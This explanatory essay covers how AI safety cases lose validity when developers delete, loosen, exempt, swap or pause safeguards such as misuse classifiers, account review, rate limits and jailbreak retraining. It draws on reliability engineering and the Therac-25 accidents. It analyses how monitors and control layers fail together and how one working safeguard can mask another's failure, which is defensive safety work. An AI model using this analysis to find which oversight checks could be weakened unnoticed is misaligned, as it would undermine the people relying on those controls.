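# Keeping a safety case valid when a safeguard is removed

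## What a safety case claims and what it means to remove a safeguard

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them to get permission to operate. Since about 2024, researchers and a few companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Many of the resulting safety cases rely on safeguards. A safeguard is anything added to a system or its surroundings to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a team that reviews suspicious accounts.

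Safeguards can also slow a system down, cost money and annoy its users, which gives developers reasons to loosen them or switch them off. Doing so changes the system that the safety case was written for, which raises the questions of whether the safety case still holds and how anyone would find out if it didn't.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims that together imply them. Evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or records of procedures, supports the smallest claims. The scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds, including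 the system with its safeguards, who can use it, the developer's assumptions, and how long the case applies. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, published its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short account of how a claim follows from the claims beneath it. Circles at the bottom, called solutions, each refer to an item of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and they may never form a loop, so no claim can support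 itself. Arrows with hollow heads lead to the conditions on a claim, such as its context or an assumption, which goes in an oval marked "A". An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that the author relies on without offering evidence. In one of the standard's examples, the strategy is to argue that engineers have eliminated every hazard, and the assumption beside it is that they have identified every credible hazard.

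Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the claim they are attached to, and authors need not repeat them lower down. If a claim about a filter has its own rectangle, with test results underneath, a reader can see which claim becomes false when the filter is removed. But if the author mentions the filter only in the context, as part of the system description, removing it undermines every claim below that point without changing their wording. GSN does not prevent this; as SCSC points out, drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true.

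### From oil platforms to AI models

Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics began to doubt that obeying design rules was enough to make an installation safe. The best-known British example is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in July 1988. The official inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations followed in 1992, according to the British safety regulator HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, and Buhl's group later the same year described how safety cases might work for frontier AI. Google DeepMind (2025) then included safety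 cases in its procedure for models with dangerous potential for misuse. Adoption is still limited. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions only a few developers, who use safety cases for partial or specific risks.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues also sorted the possible arguments into four types, which differ sharply in how much removing a safeguard weakens them. An inability argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. If that is true, removing a monitor does not affect the argument. A control argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, so removing one of those measures directly weakens it. Trustworthiness arguments rely on the model's consistently good behaviour, and deference arguments rely on the word of credible AI advisers. In 2024, Clymer and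 colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments and then on control arguments as models improved. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. If so, safety cases for those systems will have to rely more on safeguards.

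### A worked case: safeguards against misuse

One of the more fully developed control arguments is Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The authors imagine a developer whose AI assistant could, without protection, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer

- trains the model to refuse dangerous requests,
- checks the identity of account holders,
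- runs classifiers (small models that sort text into safe and dangerous) on both requests and answers,
- bans persistent offenders and reports the worst to the police,
- pays a bounty for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards,
- retrains the models every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold T. Three claims support it. C1 is that the assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one pathway. C2 is that if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, risk along that pathway stays below T. C3 supplies the condition about safeguards, that they will stay in place or improve throughout the deployment. In GSN, C0 would be the top rectangle, with C1, C2 and C3 beneath it.

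Most of the detail sits under C2. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long each member needs. An "uplift model" then converts hours into harm. Expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage per success, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Safeguards enter through p. If getting r answers takes E(r) extra hours of jailbreaking, an attacker reaches any given chance of success E(r) hours later than before, and more of them give up first. The developer computes R with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts R for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with T. The authors call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so its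 output deserves less trust than its structure.

Their developer also promises to bring risk back down within a month of seeing it head towards T. To check that a month is quick enough, they simulated a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold.

Everything under C2 depends on C3, which has very little support. The only evidence for it is the developer's procedural policies and a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The evidence does not address removal by the developer, who can remove them at any time. The policies give some protection because they require red-teaming to continue after release and a response if estimated risk rises. But the estimates are reliable only if another claim in the case is true, that the safeguards the red team attacks are no stronger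 than those users meet. If an engineer loosens the deployed classifier but not the red team's copy, the estimates will not show the increased risk.

The misuse example is a sketch about an imaginary company, so its thin support for C3 is not evidence of what real companies do, though it does fit a wider pattern. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on alignment safety cases for concentrating on whether a system is safe to release, whereas older industries argue from careful decisions made throughout a system's life. The misuse example is a partial exception because its evaluations continue after release, but it focuses on attackers getting cleverer rather than on the developer doing less.

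### One configuration, one setting

Strictly, a safety case covers one configuration of a system in one setting. Barrett and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to reuse a case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5. It was a case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They asked whether a fictional company, RobotCorp, could build on it. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants to write product code with an agent based on Gemini 2.5.

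RobotCorp could not reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, or at least not without a great deal of extra work. Google DeepMind had made the claim for use inside Google, where it could assume oversight of a certain quality, and RobotCorp would be getting the model without that oversight. The reviewers concluded that what Google DeepMind had presented as an inability argument was arguably a control argument. The threshold for harm was also too high, since the reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion and RobotCorp could accept no more than $10 million. The reviewers also found unresolved objections to the case on its own terms, but the difference in setting would have been enough to prevent its reuse. Moving the model to a new customer had the effect of removing a safeguard, even though nobody had switched anything off and the safety case read just as well as before.

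How well a safety case reads is a poor guide to whether it is valid. Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who had reviewed the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, described a safety case that produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". He called this "paper safety". The Nimrod case missed obvious risks from the start rather than going out of date, but a reader relying on the paper alone would have trouble detecting either fault. Safety cases for AI systems are more likely to go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a basic mismatch between how fast AI systems change and the rigour that assurance documents need.

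Buhl and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the scope list which changes the case already covers and which require an updated one, and that developers maintain the case as a living document. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes some similar measures. It lists the likelihood that mitigations will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" as a factor that risk assessments could consider. It also has an internal governance body review material updates to a safety case, which helps only if someone recognises a change as material.

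### Five ways to make a safeguard do less

A relaxation is any change that makes a safeguard do less. It can take five forms, some easier for a reader of the safety case to notice than others. The examples below use the safeguards from the 2025 misuse case, and all are hypothetical except the exemption.

The simplest way to remove a safeguard is to delete it. For example, a developer might delete the classifier that checks incoming requests because it delays every reply, and rely on the one that checks answers. The safety case then lists a component that no longer exists, and anyone who compares the list with the running system will notice the mismatch.

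Loosening a threshold leaves the component in place. Suppose the answer classifier used to block any answer it scored above 0.7 for danger and now blocks only those above 0.9, because it kept stopping answers to chemistry students. A classifier still reviews every answer, but the red-team results came from tests at the stricter setting.

An exemption removes a safeguard only for certain users, tests or environments. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues include one in their evaluation. The developer does not ban red-team accounts, because constant bans would leave the red team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. Instead, the developer tells the tester when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty to the score. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how hard it is to get around the identity checks. The penalty accounts for the missing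 bans in the calculation, and the safety case includes a separate claim that the penalty is conservative.

Substitution swaps one safeguard for another that is meant to do the same job. A small classifier might replace a large one, or an AI reviewer might replace the person who decides which incidents to report. If the diagram's label is just "classifier", it stays correct after the swap, but the evidence beneath it still comes from the old classifier.

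The developer may also suspend a safeguard temporarily, intending to restore it. For example, engineers might stop the daily retraining on new jailbreaks for two weeks while they move to new hardware. The safety case would be false only during those two weeks.

The motive in each of these examples is convenience, which here means any reason for relaxing a safeguard other than a finding that it is unneeded. Such reasons include delay, cost, false alarms, friction for users and ease of measurement. The term is not a criticism. A classifier that turns away a vaccine researcher also does harm, and Google DeepMind says openly that mitigations should be proportionate and balance safety with innovation. But a safety case has to cover what attackers will be able to do once the safeguard is gone, and evidence of inconvenience doesn't show that. A measurement of delay, for example, shows only how much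 the safeguard slows people down. The motive also doesn't settle whether the removal is right, because a team may start from a complaint about cost, run the tests, and find that the safeguard was doing nothing.

### An invented chatbot

An invented example makes the arithmetic of removing a safeguard easier to follow. A company runs a chatbot that faces 1,000 misuse campaigns a year, each a sustained attempt to get dangerous help. The company has three layers of safeguards, all of which must fail before harm occurs. The model refuses dangerous requests, a classifier blocks dangerous outputs, and staff review suspicious accounts and close them.

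| Layer | Campaigns that reach it | Share it fails to stop | Campaigns that get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Output classifier | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Account review | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. The company's safety case depends on that figure.

Account reviewers do not read every conversation. They learn of campaigns mainly from the classifier's flags on earlier prompts, so the 20% in the table is the failure rate of account review when the classifier is working.

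## How safeguards depend on one another

Suppose the chatbot company deletes its output classifier because it delays every reply. The account reviewers learned of most campaigns from the classifier's flags, so deleting it also weakens account review. If account review now misses, say, 90% of campaigns instead of 20%, successes rise from 0.4 a year to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90. Deleting only the classifier's row from the safety case's table would give 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20, which wrongly assumes that account review works as well as before.

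The multiplication in the original table was sound, even though the layers depended on one another. The chance that three layers A, B and C all fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has) × P(C fails, given that A and B have)

and the company had measured each rate on campaigns that had already got past the layers above. With the classifier gone, the calculation needs the rate at which reviewers miss campaigns when they have no flags to work from. The company has never measured that.

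The rate could also change for other reasons, for better or worse. Account review used to face about two campaigns a year, both of which had beaten a working classifier. It now faces 100, and many of those will be clumsier and perhaps easier to spot, but the same staff have fifty times as many to find. Even the 1,000 at the top of the table could rise once people learn that the chatbot has become easier to misuse. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden loss of safeguards in their misuse case, they assumed that the number and spacing of attempts would stay the same. A failure rate measured in the old configuration therefore may not apply to the new one, and the 90% here is only a guess.

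### Four kinds of dependence

In the misuse safety case, as in the chatbot example, some safeguards get their input from others. The bans and police reports depend on the classifiers' logs of what they have blocked, and the daily retraining uses new jailbreaks that the output classifier finds. Removing the output classifier would therefore weaken the bans, the police reports and the retraining.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger and more accurate classifier. Together with other savings, this cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4. However, harm gets through if either classifier misses it. If each classifier missed 5% of attacks, to take an invented figure, the system would let through nearly 10% of them, whereas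 two independent layers would let through 0.25%. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the system's computing cost, so developers might want to replace it with an even smaller one. Anything the replacement failed to flag would never reach the large classifier.

Safeguards may also share a component or training data. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe adds each new jailbreak to the training data of both the assistant and the classifiers. This improves both against known attacks, but a wrong label or a missing topic can leave the same gap in both. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails around generative AI, lists shared training data, base models, infrastructure and definitions of what is forbidden among the reasons layers fail together. Relaxing one safeguard can also weaken another through what they share. If engineers delete chemistry examples from the shared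 data to reduce the classifiers' false alarms, the assistant's own refusals may weaken too.

Third, one safeguard can give another time to react. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. The limits slow down anyone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that security systems have time to notice and block the unusual traffic. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second, so copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours. If the company raises the limit tenfold because researchers find it irritating, the theft takes under three hours. A security team that still needs eight hours to investigate an alert would then be too late.

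Safeguards against misuse need time as well. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's offline monitors perform better than its real-time classifiers but cannot intervene immediately, and strengthening the classifiers against a new jailbreak takes days to weeks. Slow responses are still useful because most of the ways a model could help someone build a weapon take a long time and many conversations. Real-time classifiers lengthen the process further, so without them a monitor would more often detect the dangerous conversation after it had finished.

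Finally, the evidence for one safeguard may come only from tests run while another was active. In Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation, the developer keeps retraining the models on new jailbreaks while the red team attacks them, so the hours the red team needs per answer include the effect of the retraining. If the developer pauses retraining, those hours are no longer valid evidence about the classifiers, even if the classifiers have not changed.

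Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic similarly ran a bug bounty on its new classifiers while they guarded an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and then continued the bounty with Opus 4. The early results therefore came from the classifiers combined with Sonnet 3.7's refusals, not Opus 4's. This difference may matter little, since Cunningham and colleagues, who also compared systems guarding different models, cite earlier evidence that the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. A safety case needs such an argument whenever its evidence comes from a different combination of safeguards than the one it covers.

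### When a layer counts as a layer

Chemical and fuel companies also multiply failure rates, in a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts take one cause of an accident and one consequence, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply by the probability that each layer fails. Counting a layer that isn't really there can easily make the estimated accident frequency ten times too low, so the method restricts what counts as a layer. *Spotlight on Safety*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists three conditions: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable.

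*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, treats a layer of protection as effective only if it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is not a layer by itself, because someone or something still has to stop the flow.

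An independent layer shares no sensor, valve or human operator with another layer or with whatever starts the accident. Analysts give no separate credit to a layer that does. For instance, when an operator's mistake starts the overflow, analysts following the simplest rule give no credit for the same operator responding correctly to the alarm. The guidance allows a looser standard of "sufficient" independence, but only with a detailed study of how each part could fail.

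Auditable means that the company can keep checking that the layer works, which may require a realistic functional test. Under the guidance, the company should determine how the layer's performance could degrade, what to check, and how often. AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* adds access security and management of change to the required attributes. By that standard, a layer that any engineer can quietly reconfigure doesn't qualify, even if it performs well in tests.

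Account review at the chatbot company would fail the test of independence, since most of its detection happens in the classifier. Under the strict rule it would get no separate credit, and the company would have to claim 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 successes a year in its safety case rather than 0.4. That is too pessimistic while the classifier is working. After the deletion, however, the strict rule gives 100 a year, which is close to 90, while striking out the classifier's row gives only 20. The rule overstates successes by a factor of five at the start, but it avoids the much worse mistake of understating them after the classifier is deleted.

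### A dependency map for the chatbot

A dependency map records which safeguards, claims and pieces of evidence rely on which others. To build one, the company can take each safeguard that has a failure rate in the safety case and ask what it takes as input, what it shares with other safeguards, what gives it time to act, and what else was running when its failure rate was measured. Suppose the answers for the chatbot reveal four things that are missing from the safety case.

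| Item | Failure rate claimed | What it relies on | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | 10% | Jailbreak training set | Classifier's 2%, measured only on campaigns that got past refusals |
| Output classifier | 2% | Jailbreak training set | Account review, for flags; training set, for new jailbreaks |
| Account review | 20% | Classifier flags and the last three items below | Nothing |
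| Jailbreak training set | None | Classifier, which finds new jailbreaks | Model refusals; classifier |
| Daily message limit | None | Nothing | Account review, which takes two days to act |
| Identity checks | None | Nothing | Account review, because banned users could otherwise return |
| Stored conversations | None | Nothing | Account review, because staff read them before closing an account |

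The company's calculation uses only the top three rows. The other four items have no failure rate, so removing one of them doesn't change the result. If a product team lifted the daily message limit for paying customers, the calculation would still give 0.4. But if an attacker could then finish in an afternoon what used to take a week, reviewers who need two days would miss far more than 20%.

Fuel storage operators sometimes set their own alarms to warn them that a tank is nearly full. Under the fuel storage guidance, analysts don't count these alarms as a layer of protection, because they depend on the operator who is already responsible for stopping the flow. But the guidance also tells analysts to check whether operators have come to rely on such aids to decide when to act. If they have, the figure for the operator's reliability includes the effect of the alarm, and removing the alarm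 makes that figure wrong even though the alarm was never counted as a layer.

A dependency map can contain loops, unlike a safety argument in GSN. In this map, the classifier finds jailbreaks for the training set, which improves both the classifier and the model's refusals. Removing the classifier would therefore also make refusals gradually worse. If their failure rate rose from 10% to 12%, the 90 successful attempts a year would become 108.

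### Common causes and the beta factor

A dependency map contains only the dependencies somebody has thought of. For the rest, reliability engineers add an allowance for common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. In their university teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared reason into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several items to that cause. If dirt blocks a pipe and two pressure sensors both stop working, the dirt is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, procedures and maintenance staff.

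The allowance that engineers use most is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each layer's failures into those that affect only that layer and those that disable all the layers together. Beta (β) is the fraction that belongs to the second group. For two similar layers that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and βp covers shared failures. If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so that one failure in ten is shared, the probability of joint failure is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if the layers were independent.

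Over nine tenths of that 0.0011 comes from the shared term, which extra layers do not reduce. A third layer of the same kind would lower the total only to just over 0.0010. If all three layers were independent, the total would be one in a million.

The beta factor also changes the estimated effect of removing a layer. Removing one of the two layers raises the probability of failure from 0.0011 to 0.01, about ninefold, whereas someone who assumed independence would expect a hundredfold rise. When layers share failures, assuming independence therefore makes the stack look safer than it is and each removal look more damaging than it is. When one safeguard feeds another, the same assumption makes a removal look less damaging than it is, as in the chatbot, where the expected figure was 20 and the real one was 90. A team that knows only that its safeguards are "dependent" can't tell whether it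 is overestimating or underestimating the effect of removing one.

Estimating β is difficult even for hardware. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that fixing one or two problems does not change the result. The original model also assumes identical layers. Engineers can adapt it by averaging the layers' failure rates, but the results may be unrealistic if the rates differ greatly.

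For AI safeguards, β may be much higher. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that should have been blocked, and both missed 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%. The beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.46 for these rates. Some of the overlap may come from actions that are hard for any judge, rather than from a flaw the two share. Yang's estimates of that portion range from about a third to three fifths, depending on the method. The cause of the overlap matters for fixing the judges, but it doesn't change their combined miss rate.

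### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked to what extent the same conditions would cause different alignment techniques to fail. These techniques are the training and design methods meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. In their example, one technique fails with probability 0.01. Ten others, each failing with probability 0.1, would all fail with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

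They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, a failure mode being a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For each of the 49 pairs they argued, largely from published work, whether the technique was vulnerable. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from human ratings (RLHF), from AI ratings (RLAIF) or from a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong generalisation). The others were

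- debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge,
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity,
- iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs,
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

The failure modes included sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned, collusion between AIs, and a high "safety tax", meaning the technique is so burdensome that developers may not use it.

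The three feedback methods shared nearly all their failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation were vulnerable to the same six of the seven failure modes, and RLHF to five of those six. They fail in similar ways because all three are easy to add to the way companies already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification had few failure modes, but one was a high safety tax. Debate and representation engineering complemented each other well because the only failure mode that clearly affected both was dangerous generalisation from alignment training, which affected every technique except Scientist AI.

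Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they ran no experiments. Their table and text sometimes disagree. For example, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion according to the table, but may be prone to both according to the text. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition and still rarely fail in it at the same time, so a shared failure mode doesn't establish how likely they are to fail together. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, which many safety cases rely on.

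In Dung and Mai's analysis, the techniques that fail differently from the rest tend to be the expensive ones. A developer looking for savings would drop those first and keep several cheap techniques that mostly fail in the same ways. Dung and Mai think, however, that research should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

### Can anyone show that learned systems are independent?

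A sceptic could object that it is impossible to show that two software safeguards fail independently. An engineer can check that two pumps have separate power supplies, but software fails on the inputs it handles wrongly, and nobody can list all of those for a large neural network, let alone show that two networks' lists don't overlap. Testing helps, but slowly. If two safeguards never fail together in n random tests, the result supports a joint failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a joint failure. That bound wouldn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

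Experiments mostly count against assuming that safeguards fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a well-known test by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also reports that Nogueira and colleagues found the same with programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that estimates based on measuring safeguards one at a time understated how much got past the combined safeguards.

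One way to reduce this dependence is to make the layers as different as possible. Yang also paired an AI judge with a list of 174 text-matching rules, which uses no AI model. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This is good evidence that combining different kinds of layers can work, but nobody in the experiment was trying to evade both at once. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar set.

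The other reply is that a safety case needs only an upper limit on how often all the layers fail together, even if they aren't independent. However the layers depend on one another, they can't all fail together more often than the best one fails. For Yang's two judges, that limit is 10.5%, about twice the measured rate of 5.2%. The measured rate was nearly five times the figure calculated by assuming independence. A company using the limit has to make a weaker claim, but the claim won't be false.

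*SAGE* gives a tighter limit for cases where someone can estimate γ, the probability that a common cause defeats every layer:

P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the layers' separate failure rates)

The limit never falls below γ, however good the separate layers become. If one campaign in 1,000 could exploit a flaw common to all the chatbot's safeguards, the company should expect one success a year from that flaw alone. Improving the individual layers would then never justify a claim of 0.4. The company would have to reduce γ itself, for example by using a different supplier or different training data for one of the layers. But γ is about as hard to estimate as β.

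Nobody can prove that safeguards in systems like these fail independently, and a safety case that assumes they do should be rejected. It can reasonably rely instead on limits on how often safeguards fail together, provided that the failure rates behind those limits were measured in the configuration in use. Account review's 20% failure rate would not qualify once the classifier was removed, because it was measured with the classifier's flags. Until someone measured review without those flags, the only safe figure for its failure rate would be 100%.

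Safeguards also need to stay diverse when a company swaps one for another. On Yang's test set, replacing the rules with a second AI judge would have roughly quadrupled the number of dangerous actions that got past both layers, from 7 to 29, even though that judge missed fewer on its own than the rules did (10.5% versus 13.4%).

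## How one working safeguard can hide another's failure

A safeguard's record in normal operation is the easiest way to estimate how often it fails, but that record can be badly misleading when several safeguards protect the same system, because one that works can hide a fault in another. A latent fault is a defect that has no visible effect until circumstances change. Masking occurs when a working safeguard hides a latent fault in another safeguard.

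The argument that masking leads people astray goes like this:

1. The early layers stop most trouble before it gets to the later ones.
2. The later layers therefore seldom have to act.
3. A fault in a layer that seldom acts has no visible effect, so it can stay there for years.
4. Nothing bad happens, and people take the clean record as evidence that every layer works.

Only the last step is a mistake. A clean record is evidence that the layers together have been good enough to handle the problems that have occurred so far. It is much weaker evidence about any single layer, and almost no evidence about a layer that never had to act.

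A later layer can also hide an earlier layer's failure. If the later layer catches what the earlier one missed, nobody gets hurt and the earlier layer's fault may go unrepaired. An investigator is more likely to find this kind of hidden failure, because the later layer may leave a trace when it acts, such as a log entry or a blown fuse.

The psychologist James Reason gave the argument its best-known form in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). He distinguished active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which can lie dormant until they combine with a local trigger. He wrote that engineered protection had made many technologies largely proof against single failures, but that having so many defences "renders the system opaque to those who control it".

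Reason cited a 1984 work by Rasmussen and Pedersen for the distinction between active and latent failures. He also cited Jens Rasmussen's earlier finding that maintenance errors, most often omitted steps, play a major part in incidents at nuclear plants. Such omissions easily become latent faults. If a technician forgets to reopen the valve on a backup pump, nothing happens until someone needs the pump. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace how Reason's ideas grew into the "Swiss cheese model" over about ten years. Rasmussen also took part in the debates of that period, so it is hard to credit the argument to one person.

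Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body, but admitted that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory". He thought it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. The same worry applies to masking, because knowing that safeguards might be broken without showing it is not much use unless people can find out which ones are.

### Two machines with the same fault

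The Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, were radiotherapy machines that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what went wrong with them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, using a beam current about 100 times greater than in electron treatment. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them. The target and filter sat on a rotating turntable, along with the magnets that spread the beam during electron treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the beam came on, the patient could receive a massive dose.

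On the Therac-20, the computer was a convenience added to hardware that could work without it. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks stopped the machine from running in an unsafe state. When the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25, it chose not to duplicate all of these safeguards and relied more on software. Leveson and Turner don't establish AECL's exact reasons, but they describe a general trend of companies deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware.

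AECL also reused software from earlier machines. It developed the Therac-25's program from the Therac-6's and borrowed routines for electron treatment from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents.

### Six overdoses

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation).

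| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Never established |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | AECL suspected a switch; Leveson and Turner think software more likely |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Needed skin grafts; survived with minor disability | Never established |
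| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Fault in the data-entry software |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL re-created it | Died three weeks later | The same data-entry fault |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | A different software fault |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. One software routine had already set up the beam from her first entry, while another moved the turntable to match the correction. Apparently nothing in the software compared the two. The fault appeared only when someone made the correction quickly, and this operator had become fast with practice.

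In the March accident, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Harmless stoppages were common (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days), so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and the clinic put it back into service. Leveson and Turner report that after the second overdose, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger the malfunction, though Hager needed some practice to type fast enough.

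A counter overflow caused the 1987 accident at Yakima. The software checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the variable, which had a maximum of 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

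After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same data-entry fault. At first he couldn't reproduce it. But the centre used the machine for teaching, and Borger had noticed that it blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. This had happened ever since the centre acquired the machine.

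New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found by experimenting that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and that the cause was the same bug that had killed the Tyler patients. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The interlocks had prevented any injury, so nobody had recognised the fault before the Therac-25 accidents.

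### What AECL's safety analysis assumed

In March 1983, AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analysis left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It apparently counted computer failures only if faulty hardware or random disturbances caused them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

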